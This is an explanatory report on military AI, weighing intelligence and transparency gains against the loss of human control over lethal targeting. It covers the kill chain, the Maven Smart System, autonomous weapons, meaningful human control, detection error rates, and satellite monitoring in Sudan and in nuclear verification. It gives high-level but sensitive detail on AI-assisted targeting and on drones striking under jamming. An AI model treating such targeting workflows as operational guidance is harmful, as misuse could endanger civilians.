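# Do the intelligence and transparency gains of military AI outweigh the risk of losing human control over lethal decisions?

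## What is being weighed against what?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan supplies, train staff, find targets and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. AI is software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal people have set, usually after learning from examples. Supporters argue that these systems make war better informed, more precise and easier to monitor. Critics say they weaken or remove human judgement over whom to kill.

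The two effects are hard to weigh separately because they often come from the same software. A program that recognises trucks in drone video can mark them on an analyst's screen, and much the same program can choose which truck to strike if it is installed on the drone and controls the warhead. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect people in armed conflict and promotes the law of war, said in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn some existing weapons into autonomous ones.

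In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) counted 18 military tasks in command, information management, logistics and training that come "upstream" of selecting and striking a target. She concluded that using AI for these tasks also affects the use of force "downstream". She added that decision makers may find the upstream uses less controversial, perhaps because they are less visible, and may therefore be more likely to adopt them.

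### The targeting process

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. Staff plan "deliberate" attacks roughly 72 to 96 hours ahead. "Dynamic" targeting handles targets identified too late for the plan, in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*.

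An invented case shows what happens at each step. A drone over a contested district films a flatbed truck leaving a farm at dusk.

An analyst monitoring a dozen video feeds may miss the truck while looking at a different feed. Image-recognition software can scan every frame of every feed and flag the truck.

To fix the target, staff establish where it is and what it is. Here software can combine the video with satellite images, radar, mobile phone signals and social media posts. The camera supplies what the US Air Force calls physical characteristics, such as size and shape. According to the manual, functional characteristics (what the target does for the enemy) are often hard to discern because in most cases nobody can observe them directly, and reaching a plausible conclusion may take speculation and a good deal of reasoning. For example, a camera can show a truck, but a person or software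 has to infer that it is carrying ammunition.

Tracking means following the same truck through traffic and under trees. Software does this well when the view is clear. If it loses the truck and picks up a similar one, every later step concerns the wrong vehicle. The ICRC warns more generally in its submission that when several systems feed one decision, an error in one can cascade through the rest.

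At the "target" step, staff decide whether to attack and with what, and a person with the authority to do so approves or rejects the strike. AI can rank the truck against other possible targets, propose a munition and estimate how many civilians the blast would reach. Some states already compute expected civilian casualties by machine, according to the ICRC, and commanders use the figure as one source among several.

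Then someone engages the target. In the ordinary case, an operator fires a missile at a particular truck, and software may help the missile stay locked on to it. In another case, the operator's launch might look identical from the ground, but the weapon carries only a description of trucks and searches for a match.

Analysts assess the result of a strike by comparing images from before and after it, and software can do part of the comparison. If staff record a farmer's truck as a destroyed ammunition carrier, the false record becomes part of the data that people and programs use for the next search.

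### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies throughout this process, and three of its rules matter most. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm.

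How these rules apply depends on facts that change. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. The truck at the farm could be a lawful target at noon and a protected object by dusk without looking any different.

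Military strikes can harm civilians in two ways. Misidentification means mistaking a civilian person or object for a military target, such as a truck carrying potatoes for one carrying ammunition. Incidental harm occurs when a strike on a correctly identified target also harms civilians, such as a family walking past an ammunition truck. Better recognition of trucks helps prevent misidentification, but only a search for civilians near the target would detect the family.

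### Three classes of system

Many arguments about "military AI" go wrong because the speakers have different systems in mind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that criticisms of one type of system do not always apply to another, so a debate has to specify the system and its use. Most of the dispute concerns three classes of system.

Some military AI only analyses data and does not propose attacks. It turns sensor data into something a person can read, such as a label on a vehicle, a summary of radio intercepts, or an alert that a bridge is no longer standing.

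A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues recount that such software has existed since the 1970s, when programmers wrote its decision rules by hand. Machine learning now lets developers train it on large amounts of data. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform, is a decision-support system. In the example, a decision-support system puts the truck on a list of suggested targets. Decision support is hard to separate from plain analysis, because a label such as "probable ammunition carrier" already hints at what to do.

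The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon will hit, and probably does not know when or where it will strike. For the truck, the profile might be a flatbed of a certain length with a warm engine, heading east. The ICRC warns about a similar case, in which a weapon set to hit enemy soldiers' converted utility trucks carries a high risk of striking similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

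A landmine meets this definition even though it uses no AI, because the victim's step triggers the explosion. A drone does not meet it merely by flying itself to a district, nor does a missile merely by locking on to a truck its operator has picked, because neither function involves choosing the target. Decision-support systems also fall outside the definition, so many proposals for new rules would not cover them, although they may influence far more strikes than the weapons it covers.

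### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own, and a person can only supervise and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack after activation.

Outlook India (2026) reports in a survey of national positions that states have not agreed on these labels as legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is used and whether an operator can step in before the strike. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, so a weapon can have a human on the loop and still be autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

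Another difficulty with "in the loop" is that the phrase describes only the approval, not the steps before it. An officer who personally approves a strike on a truck is in the loop even if software found the truck, identified it, tracked it and moved it to the top of the target list.

### Meaningful human control

For this reason, much of the debate has moved to a more demanding standard called meaningful human control, under which the person has enough information, time and power to make the decision to use force their own. People disagree about what the standard requires. The Red Cross report *Expert Meeting* (2021) recorded broad agreement that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but much less clarity about what type and degree of control that means.

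Researchers and campaigners list different requirements for human control. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, ask whether the person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names training, information, time and procedures. Three conditions cover what an investigator could check after a strike.

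The first is information. The officer approving the strike on the truck should see the evidence behind the label, how current it is and how often the software gets such labels wrong. The ICRC asks developers to build interfaces that show how inputs lead to outputs without overwhelming the user with detail, so showing only a red box around the truck and the word "hostile" would not be enough.

The officer also needs time to use that information. Forty seconds may be plenty to assess an incoming missile, which has no civilian use, but far too little to assess a truck that may belong to a farmer. Human Rights Watch adds that if an army chooses a faster method of attack, it cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

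An officer has the power to refuse if they have the authority to reject the software's recommendation, the equipment lets them do so before impact, and they are not punished for it. Refusals leave evidence, so if officers approved every one of several thousand recommendations, either the software was remarkably good or the officers were not really making the decisions.

All three conditions can be met on paper but fail in practice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The ICRC describes the result as a "human rubber stamp", someone who launches an attack based solely on the system's output without weighing the other information reasonably available. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It can also lead to deaths, if the officer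 overrules a correct warning that the truck is carrying children.

Autonomous weapons make the standard even harder to meet, because nobody reviews the particular target. One answer is to make the judgement earlier, when the weapon is activated. The ICRC holds that the user must then assess every strike the weapon might make, over its whole area and running time, which is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* is stricter, arguing that human input at earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use, and that weapons may have to work at human speed. Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons disagree about how much an early decision can count for.

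### Who sees whom

The other side of the scales holds knowledge, and here "transparency" has at least three meanings that have little to do with one another.

The ordinary intelligence gain is that an army may see more of its enemy. A drone and its software, for example, can reveal a truck that would have passed unnoticed.

Military AI may let a state see more of what a rival is doing, which can matter most in peacetime. If software can search satellite images of a whole country for new missile sites or massing troops, military preparations become harder to hide, and governments may find it easier to check whether others keep their agreements.

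The public may learn more about how its own forces choose targets, how often they are wrong and what part the software played. Human Rights Watch calls for this kind of transparency, urging states to disclose the role of AI in their use of force and its effects on civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not currently always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack.

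A gain in one of these is not evidence of a gain in another. The army may get an excellent view from the video of the truck, but the public will see nothing if the army classifies it. Engineers also use "transparency" to mean whether a person can follow how a program reached its output. That property is better called explainability, and it is part of the information condition of human control.

### The main positions

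Those who think the gains outweigh the risks start from how little commanders usually know. Decision-support software can combine data from many sources in seconds, and autonomous weapons can find targets where jamming has cut the radio link. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* attributes both claims to promoters before turning to the dangers. Supporters also argue that better-informed commanders can spare more people, and that an army that forgoes AI gives an advantage to armies that use it.

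Human Rights Watch thinks the risks outweigh the gains, at least for now. It argues that armies adopt these systems faster than anyone can test them, attack too quickly to take proper precautions, and weaken the judgement the law depends on. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. This would go well beyond a ban on autonomous weapons, since it would also stop the use of much software that only makes recommendations.

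Others think the benefits and the dangers can be separated. The ICRC is close to this position. It accepts that careful use of decision support may reduce civilian harm, but it would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strictly limit the rest. Public opinion leans the same way. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but respondents did not reject military AI as a whole. Governments have not yet agreed where to draw the line. In November 2026 a UN conference agreed to work for two more years on an instrument for autonomous weapons, without a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

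A survey of where people want the line between decision support and autonomous weapons cannot show that the line will hold once both use the same software. Under the ICRC's recommendations, decision-support systems must not produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

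## What does AI add to military intelligence?

Armed forces collect far more imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts can examine. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. Keeping up with Maxar alone would therefore take about 31,000 analysts, and the US military's own drones and satellites collect far more.

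The data also came in incompatible formats. Analysts had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was defending his own programme, but his estimate helps explain why a tool for reviewing video grew into a system for combining almost all kinds of data.

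### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon launched Cukor's programme, Project Maven, in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. In its first deployment, in Somalia that year, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of *Project Maven*, a history by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The operators later found some use for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

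Google decided to leave the project in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, which was controversial within his team, as Manson told the Carnegie Endowment. Palantir, a data-integration company, built the version that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. From 2022, the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, up to 267 in a day.

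Reports often mix up figures for two products called Maven. NGA Maven is image-analysis software from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform for intelligence from all kinds of sources, as Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said Palantir's platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US had gone to war with Iran.

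### How the Maven Smart System works

The system starts with data feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Such feeds can include imagery, radar, intercepted signals and readiness reports from friendly units.

Computer-vision software then searches the images. Developers train it on many labelled pictures, including pictures of things that only resemble the object they want to find. When the software detects something similar to that object in a new image, it draws a box around it and labels it. On the user's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

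Detection software of this type usually also produces a confidence score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before a box appears. Raising the threshold means fewer tractors are mistaken for tanks, but more tanks are missed. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that American intelligence and defence organisations have only limited doctrine for handling such scores.

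Analysts are still responsible for confirming or rejecting the algorithm's labels, and CSIS describes the process as quick and straightforward. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm rapidly: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The platform shows the detections on a shared map with any other information it has about the place. This fusion is its main difference from plain image recognition. An intercepted call might suggest what the truck at the farm is carrying, but an analyst still has to establish that the call and the truck are connected, because two reports can appear side by side on a map and be unrelated.

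The platform also helps users choose a weapon. Once a user selects a target, it proposes aircraft or other units that could strike the target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

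In late 2024 the platform gained Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military can use the model. An analyst can question the data in ordinary language instead of searching each database. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Klare writes that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance, and use damage reports to draw up new lists within minutes.

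Much of the public detail about these language tools comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, and a well-known 2023 demonstration showed features the company was still planning. Errors can also pass from one system to the next. If the vision software labels a tractor as a tank, the language model's summary will probably repeat the mistake.

### What the published gains measure

Most of the published figures come from people who built, bought or ran the system. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, gave several in a 2025 speech, which the agency published as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). He gave another to Defense Daily, which reported it in *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. The best-known comparison appeared earlier, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study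 of how the Army developed the system.

| Figure | Who states it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024 | Manson, cited by CSIS | Amount of input |
| About 20 staff matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, later Whitworth | Staff needed |
| Hours reduced to minutes, from sensing to engaging a target | Whitworth, on one unit's exercise | Speed |
| Models run with 80% less delay than a year earlier | Whitworth | Speed |
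| Analysts sorted 40% more imagery in a year | Whitworth, quoted by Defense Daily | Volume |
| Tenfold gain from computer vision, then fivefold from language models | Unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, cited by CSIS | Speed |
| 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days with Maven's help | Stanley, quoted by Harper | Volume |

The staffing comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practises finding, choosing and firing on targets. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that about 20 people using the platform matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, but she gives no test results for the claim. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025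 and CSIS quoted it in 2026, but this repetition is not evidence that anyone has measured it more than once.

Probasco and Whitworth both describe 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as a rate Army leaders hope to reach. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that tracks civilian harm, instead presents it as something the system can already do. If a cell of 20 people did reach that rate, with one person making each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per target and no time for other work.

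The tenfold and fivefold gains are also hard to reconcile with the record in Iran. If they multiply, computer vision and language models together should make targeting fifty times faster. Yet US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase on what was possible before the platform existed. Press reports say the language model was already in use by then. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets an army can hit, so a count of strikes is a poor measure of the software's contribution.

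Speed is valuable in intelligence because a missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a fast report can be more accurate than a slow one by the time someone uses it. An army that needs fewer people to sort images could also assign more people to checking, but the published figures do not show whether this happens. Whitworth told his audience that nothing in targeting matters more than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, then said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models produced their predictions.

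### How often is the software right?

In the main public figures on accuracy, reported in a Military Times article about the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30%. Military Times credits these numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are at least two years behind the software now in use.

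It is also unclear what "correct" means. The software might have found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images, or 60 of every 100 objects it called tanks might really have been tanks. The second measure matters more to people in a truck that the software mistakes for a tank. Neither measures how well the whole platform picks targets once analysts have reviewed the labels and consulted other sources.

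The human figure makes the software look worse than it may be in practice. Suppose the percentages are shares of tanks found, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images. If the tanks are spread evenly across the images, the analysts will find about 8 in every 100, while software that searches every image will find 60. The strongest argument for automated detection is that software can find more tanks by searching more images, even if a person is better at judging any single one.

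Newer evidence is mostly descriptive. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven, and by May 2025 the agency had accredited two AI models under its own standards, including one that NGA Maven uses. No official accuracy rate more recent than the 2024 figures appears to be public. Developers have had time to improve the software, and Probasco describes them doing so after soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. Manson told NPR that people had assured her the errors could be kept down rather well (Burnett and Kelly, 2026). She thought this needed continual testing.

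Accuracy also depends on how fine a distinction the user needs. Pierson explains that an analyst can often work knowing only that an object is a tank or a truck, while someone planning a strike may need to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. Telling them apart takes detailed labelled examples, which go out of date as the enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. She considers the technology mature and wants machines to do the first search of all imagery by default. But she reports that American analysts still do most of this work by hand, so the growth in Maven's user numbers does not show that software has replaced them.

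Camouflage also limits automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets his company looks for, because the Russians hide them. He expects it to work better in large offensives, when equipment is in the open. Users may not be able to see this difference in a program's confidence score. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A general involved blamed the training data.

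### Why most alarms can be false

Most objects in many war zones are not military, so a detector that is much more than 60% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Suppose software examines 100,000 objects, of which 1% are military. It detects 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 900 of the 1,000 military objects, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 civilian ones, so only about 15% of its 5,850 flags are correct. The developer could still truthfully say that the software classified about 95% of all the objects correctly.

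In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are military, *d* the share of those that the software detects, and *f* the share of civilian objects it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of objects that are military. If half of the 100,000 objects were military, as they might be near a front line, the same software would produce 45,000 correct flags and 2,500 false ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. The share of wrong flags measured on a tank range may therefore be no guide to the share in a city, even if the software distinguishes military from civilian objects equally well in both places.

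If 1% of the objects are military, as in the original example, a second check with the same detection and false-alarm rates would keep 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 248 of the 4,950 false ones, provided its errors are independent of the software's. About 77% of the remaining flags would be right, but the two checks together would miss 190 military objects, compared with 100 for the software alone.

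The second check must be independent of the first, which is hard to achieve. A second camera may mistake the same wooden decoy for a tank. If both checks rely on one faulty record, the second will approve every false flag from the first, and the share of flags that are correct will stay at 15%. Likewise, 179 data sources do not amount to 179 independent checks, because several may repeat one old report. Grand-Clément observed that armed forces use AI to help them handle data, yet the AI itself depends on good data. Preliminary findings on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 pointed to outdated intelligence.

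### When a false alarm is cheap

A list on which 15% of the entries are right would be indefensible as a bombing list, but it is very useful for choosing which objects to look at again. It reduces the number an analyst has to review from 100,000 to 5,850 and still includes nine-tenths of the military ones.

Pierson describes Chinese systems that monitor the South China Sea by combining satellite images, coastal sensor data and the identification signals that ships broadcast. The systems establish what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, such as a vessel loitering, a change of formation or new construction near a disputed reef. She attributes their advantage to continuous watching and earlier warning, which do not require the software to classify every vessel correctly. She draws on open-source reporting and commercial imagery, and gives no error rate for the systems.

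She also reports that China has connected them to its command-and-control networks and fields them faster than the United States does, which makes their output somewhat harder for people to interpret. Faster links to commanders make a warning more useful, but they can also leave less time to check whether it is a false alarm before anyone acts on it.

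## Who can see more of military activity because of AI?

Armies have gained more from AI surveillance than anyone else, because they own the drones and can act within minutes on what they find. Arms inspectors and human rights investigators use similar software, but they mostly work from commercial satellite images, and often only after the event. Neither inspectors nor investigators can see much of how armies use AI.

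### Is the battlefield transparent?

In May 2022 a Russian battalion tried to cross the Donets River in eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian drone had already found the crossing site, and the battalion lost more than 70 armoured vehicles and almost 500 soldiers to artillery fire. Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024) open *At the Other Side of the Hill*, their study of "battlefield transparency", with this case. They define the term as the ability to locate what is happening in an area in near real time and act on it, using connected sensors, data processing and weapons.

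Some analysts think such surveillance has permanently changed land warfare. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that constant observation and precise weapons have altered how armies manoeuvre. AI contributes mainly by sorting what the sensors collect. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ukraine's Delta system and a Palantir product scan thousands of hours of footage for vehicles and troop movements, which cuts the time to a decision from days to minutes. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise up to 64 types of military target on its own and transmit their coordinates despite jamming.

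Sceptics point to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and surprised Russian forces despite their many drones and satellites. The US Army's training command, TRADOC, explains how in *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (2024). Ukraine's commander planned the attack with only a few senior officers, probably face to face to prevent Russian interception. Soldiers told reporters they learned of the operation only hours before it began. Early reports cited by the Atlantic Council also credited radio silence and electronic warfare. According to *The Illusion of Transparency*, Russian sensors could detect the Ukrainian forces, but Russian commanders did not understand what those forces were for.

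The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Garnier and Néron-Bancel conclude that technology now gives observers the advantage in locating vehicles, but still favours the side trying to hide its intentions. Image recognition helps little with intentions because an exercise and an invasion can begin with the same trucks on the same road. Famous cases cannot settle how much armies see. A fair test would measure the share of all movements that sensors caught, and the total would have to include movements the observer never learned about.

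An army can still hide even its vehicles by covering them with nets, disguising them, building decoys or disrupting the sensors. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic about finding hidden equipment than the Ukrainian drone maker quoted earlier. It reports that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, and that the range of automatic recognition in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. It adds that the models need constant new data from the front as the enemy adapts. Opponents can also attack the software itself, as He (2026) discusses in *The emerging AI battlespace*.

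Jamming can leave an army able to see a target but unable to hit it. At the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, Russian electronic warfare reduced the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6%, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Jamming also cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian developers have put recognition software on drones that lets them finish the last few hundred metres of an attack without the pilot. The pilot has usually chosen the target by then, but developers trying to keep drones working under jamming are also trying to make them depend less on people.

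### How software finds a change in satellite images

Inspectors and investigators rarely have a drone overhead, so they usually compare satellite images of the same place from different dates. Software can make the first comparison for them. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes a system that does this to find fires in Sudan's civil war. Its test cases include a reported airstrike on the Gandahar Market in Omdurman on 25 May 2024.

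The analysis used two images of the market, one from 13 May and one from the day of the strike. Both came from Planet, whose satellites photograph most places almost daily, with each pixel covering three metres of ground. The software adjusts colour and brightness so that differences between cameras do not look like damage, then cuts both images into matching squares of 32 by 32 pixels, about 96 metres across. Roughly 470 squares cover the test area.

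A neural network turns each square into a list of 128 numbers that describe its shapes and textures. The network learned by compressing and reconstructing images of floods, burn scars and other disasters. Labelled examples are scarce during a war, but this method didn't require anyone to label pictures of burned Sudanese houses.

The program then compares the two lists for each square. If *a* is the list from before the strike and *b* the list from after it:

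change score = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is zero if the two lists point in the same direction, meaning that the square looks much as it did before, and it rises as they diverge. An analyst can start with the squares that score highest. A high score shows only that something changed. It doesn't distinguish a burned market from a flooded one or identify who started a fire.

Across five incidents, the system found a larger share of the burned squares than three standard methods. It could deliver results within about 24 to 30 hours in good conditions. But the five test areas together covered less than 19 square kilometres, while Sudan covers about 1.9 million, or some 200 million squares. If the system wrongly flagged one unchanged square in a thousand, one search of the whole country would produce about 200,000 false alarms. The system is therefore most useful when people already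 know roughly where to look.

Similar tools already cover larger areas in natural disasters. After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, *HASTE* (2026), a damage-mapping platform, used images from three companies to assess about 72,000 buildings. The software flagged 8,400 as damaged, and the team marked another 3,000 as unknown because of cloud. The method tends to miss some damaged buildings because it ignores rubble that falls outside a building's original outline. In a war, somebody may also try to hide or fake damage.

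### Can states check on each other?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It has few inspectors for thousands of facilities. The IAEA reports that AI already helps it analyse data and review surveillance video, which frees staff for other work. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada Iturria, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency also uses AI to search satellite images and scientific publications for undeclared nuclear activities.

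The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that the organisation combines data on ground vibrations, sound in air and water, and traces of radioactive material. Because these signals are physically different, they come closer to independent checks than several photographs of the same site would.

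AI cannot supply information that sensors never recorded. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that satellites can see a missile move but cannot tell a nuclear weapon from a conventional one. Making nuclear material usually takes large plants, but a small laboratory may be enough for a weapon's final assembly, so inspectors need access to buildings. Erickson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes that when inspectors lose their seals and cameras, they lose an unbroken record of what happened at a site. Outsiders now follow North Korea's nuclear programme only through satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. AI can search those sources more thoroughly, but it cannot reconstruct what happened inside a building during the years missing from the record.

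AI may also help the country that is hiding something. Allison and Herzog describe this race with a simple index:

relative advantage = *P* − *D*

Here *P* is a state's ability to hide a weapons programme, and *D* is the ability of others to detect it. The assumed values today are 20 for *P* and 50 for *D*, so the index, *P* − *D*, is −30, an advantage for the detectors. In the scenarios, commercial AI raises *P* quickly until growth levels off, while *D* rises in jumps after crises, as it did when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index becomes positive, hiding becomes the better option. The values were chosen to explore what might happen, not to forecast it. Secrecy, validation rules or bureaucracy may also keep promising detection software unused for years, while anyone can buy a general-purpose AI model.

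Ceasefire monitors could use change detection on images to check whether tanks have left a buffer zone or new trenches have appeared. The images would be less useful for settling the usual argument about who fired first, since a crater looks the same whichever side began the exchange.

Some governments also hope AI will give early warning of attacks on civilians. Morocco's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a contribution to international discussions, suggests that AI could distinguish a harmless crowd from a hostile one in drone video, or detect a sudden rise in violent language on social media. It presents these uses as opportunities and gives no test results. Massacres are rare compared with angry crowds and angry posts, so the base-rate problem would apply to these alerts too.

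Satellite images from 13 April 2024 show fires around El Fasher, Sudan, where forces led by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had attacked about 17 villages. Fighting that damaged at least 7,800 structures in the east of the city began 26 days later. Software that flagged the village fires within 30 hours would have given outsiders more than three weeks to respond. But tensions had been rising since March and both sides were preparing for battle, so outsiders may have lacked the will to act more than they lacked a warning.

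### What can the public find out?

Open-source investigators use material available to people outside government, such as commercial satellite images, videos and witness accounts. The Sudan Conflict Observatory, for example, documented the killing of more than a thousand civilians in El Geneina by June 2023.

People still do most of this work. Atwal and colleagues acknowledge that manual interpretation remains common in assessing war damage, and their own test depended on it. They chose five incidents that others had already reported and that analysts linked to the Observatory had checked by hand. The test showed that their software could have flagged these attacks quickly, but the software did not discover them. Training other systems also takes a lot of human labour. For *Changes in Gaza* (2025), researchers assembled 922 pairs of satellite images and marked the changed pixels as one of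 six types, including damaged buildings, damaged farmland and new camps, to train software to recognise them.

The Ukrainian government provides the clearest case of AI speeding up the documentation of suspected war crimes. Kostiuk and colleagues report that more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials have used facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI to identify over 230,000 Russians on Ukrainian soil, which has helped link some of them to alleged crimes. Comparing that many faces with a large photo collection by hand would be impractical. A match can suggest who was present but does not establish what that person did, and a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion. The officials also belong to one side in the war, so outsiders have reason to want the evidence checked independently.

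Investigators depend on images that others control. In March 2025, Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to the company's images through a government programme, during a dispute over peace talks. If Washington can cut off an army it has been arming, a small human rights group has little protection against losing access. Such groups may also be unable to afford the sharpest images. Publishing what they find can also help an army. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, notes that a civilian with a smartphone can expose moving troops in seconds.

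AI can also weaken this evidence. Parada Iturria and colleagues warn that nuclear inspectors may encounter AI-generated fakes among their open sources. A government can also use the possibility of fakes as an excuse to dismiss a genuine image of a mass grave. An image of the same place from another company's satellite is a good check, if one exists.

Genuine data can also mislead. GEOAI (2026), a newsletter from a Lebanese research group, re-examined radar data on the June 2025 American strike on Iran's Fordow nuclear site. It warned that several analyses in circulation looked questionable or did not explain their methods clearly. Easier tools let more people publish findings, including people who do not know how to interpret radar.

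### Can outsiders see how an army uses AI?

Armies kept their targeting decisions secret long before they had AI, so the software does not explain all of the secrecy. But using AI raises the new question of what part the software played in a decision, and even the armies may be unable to answer it.

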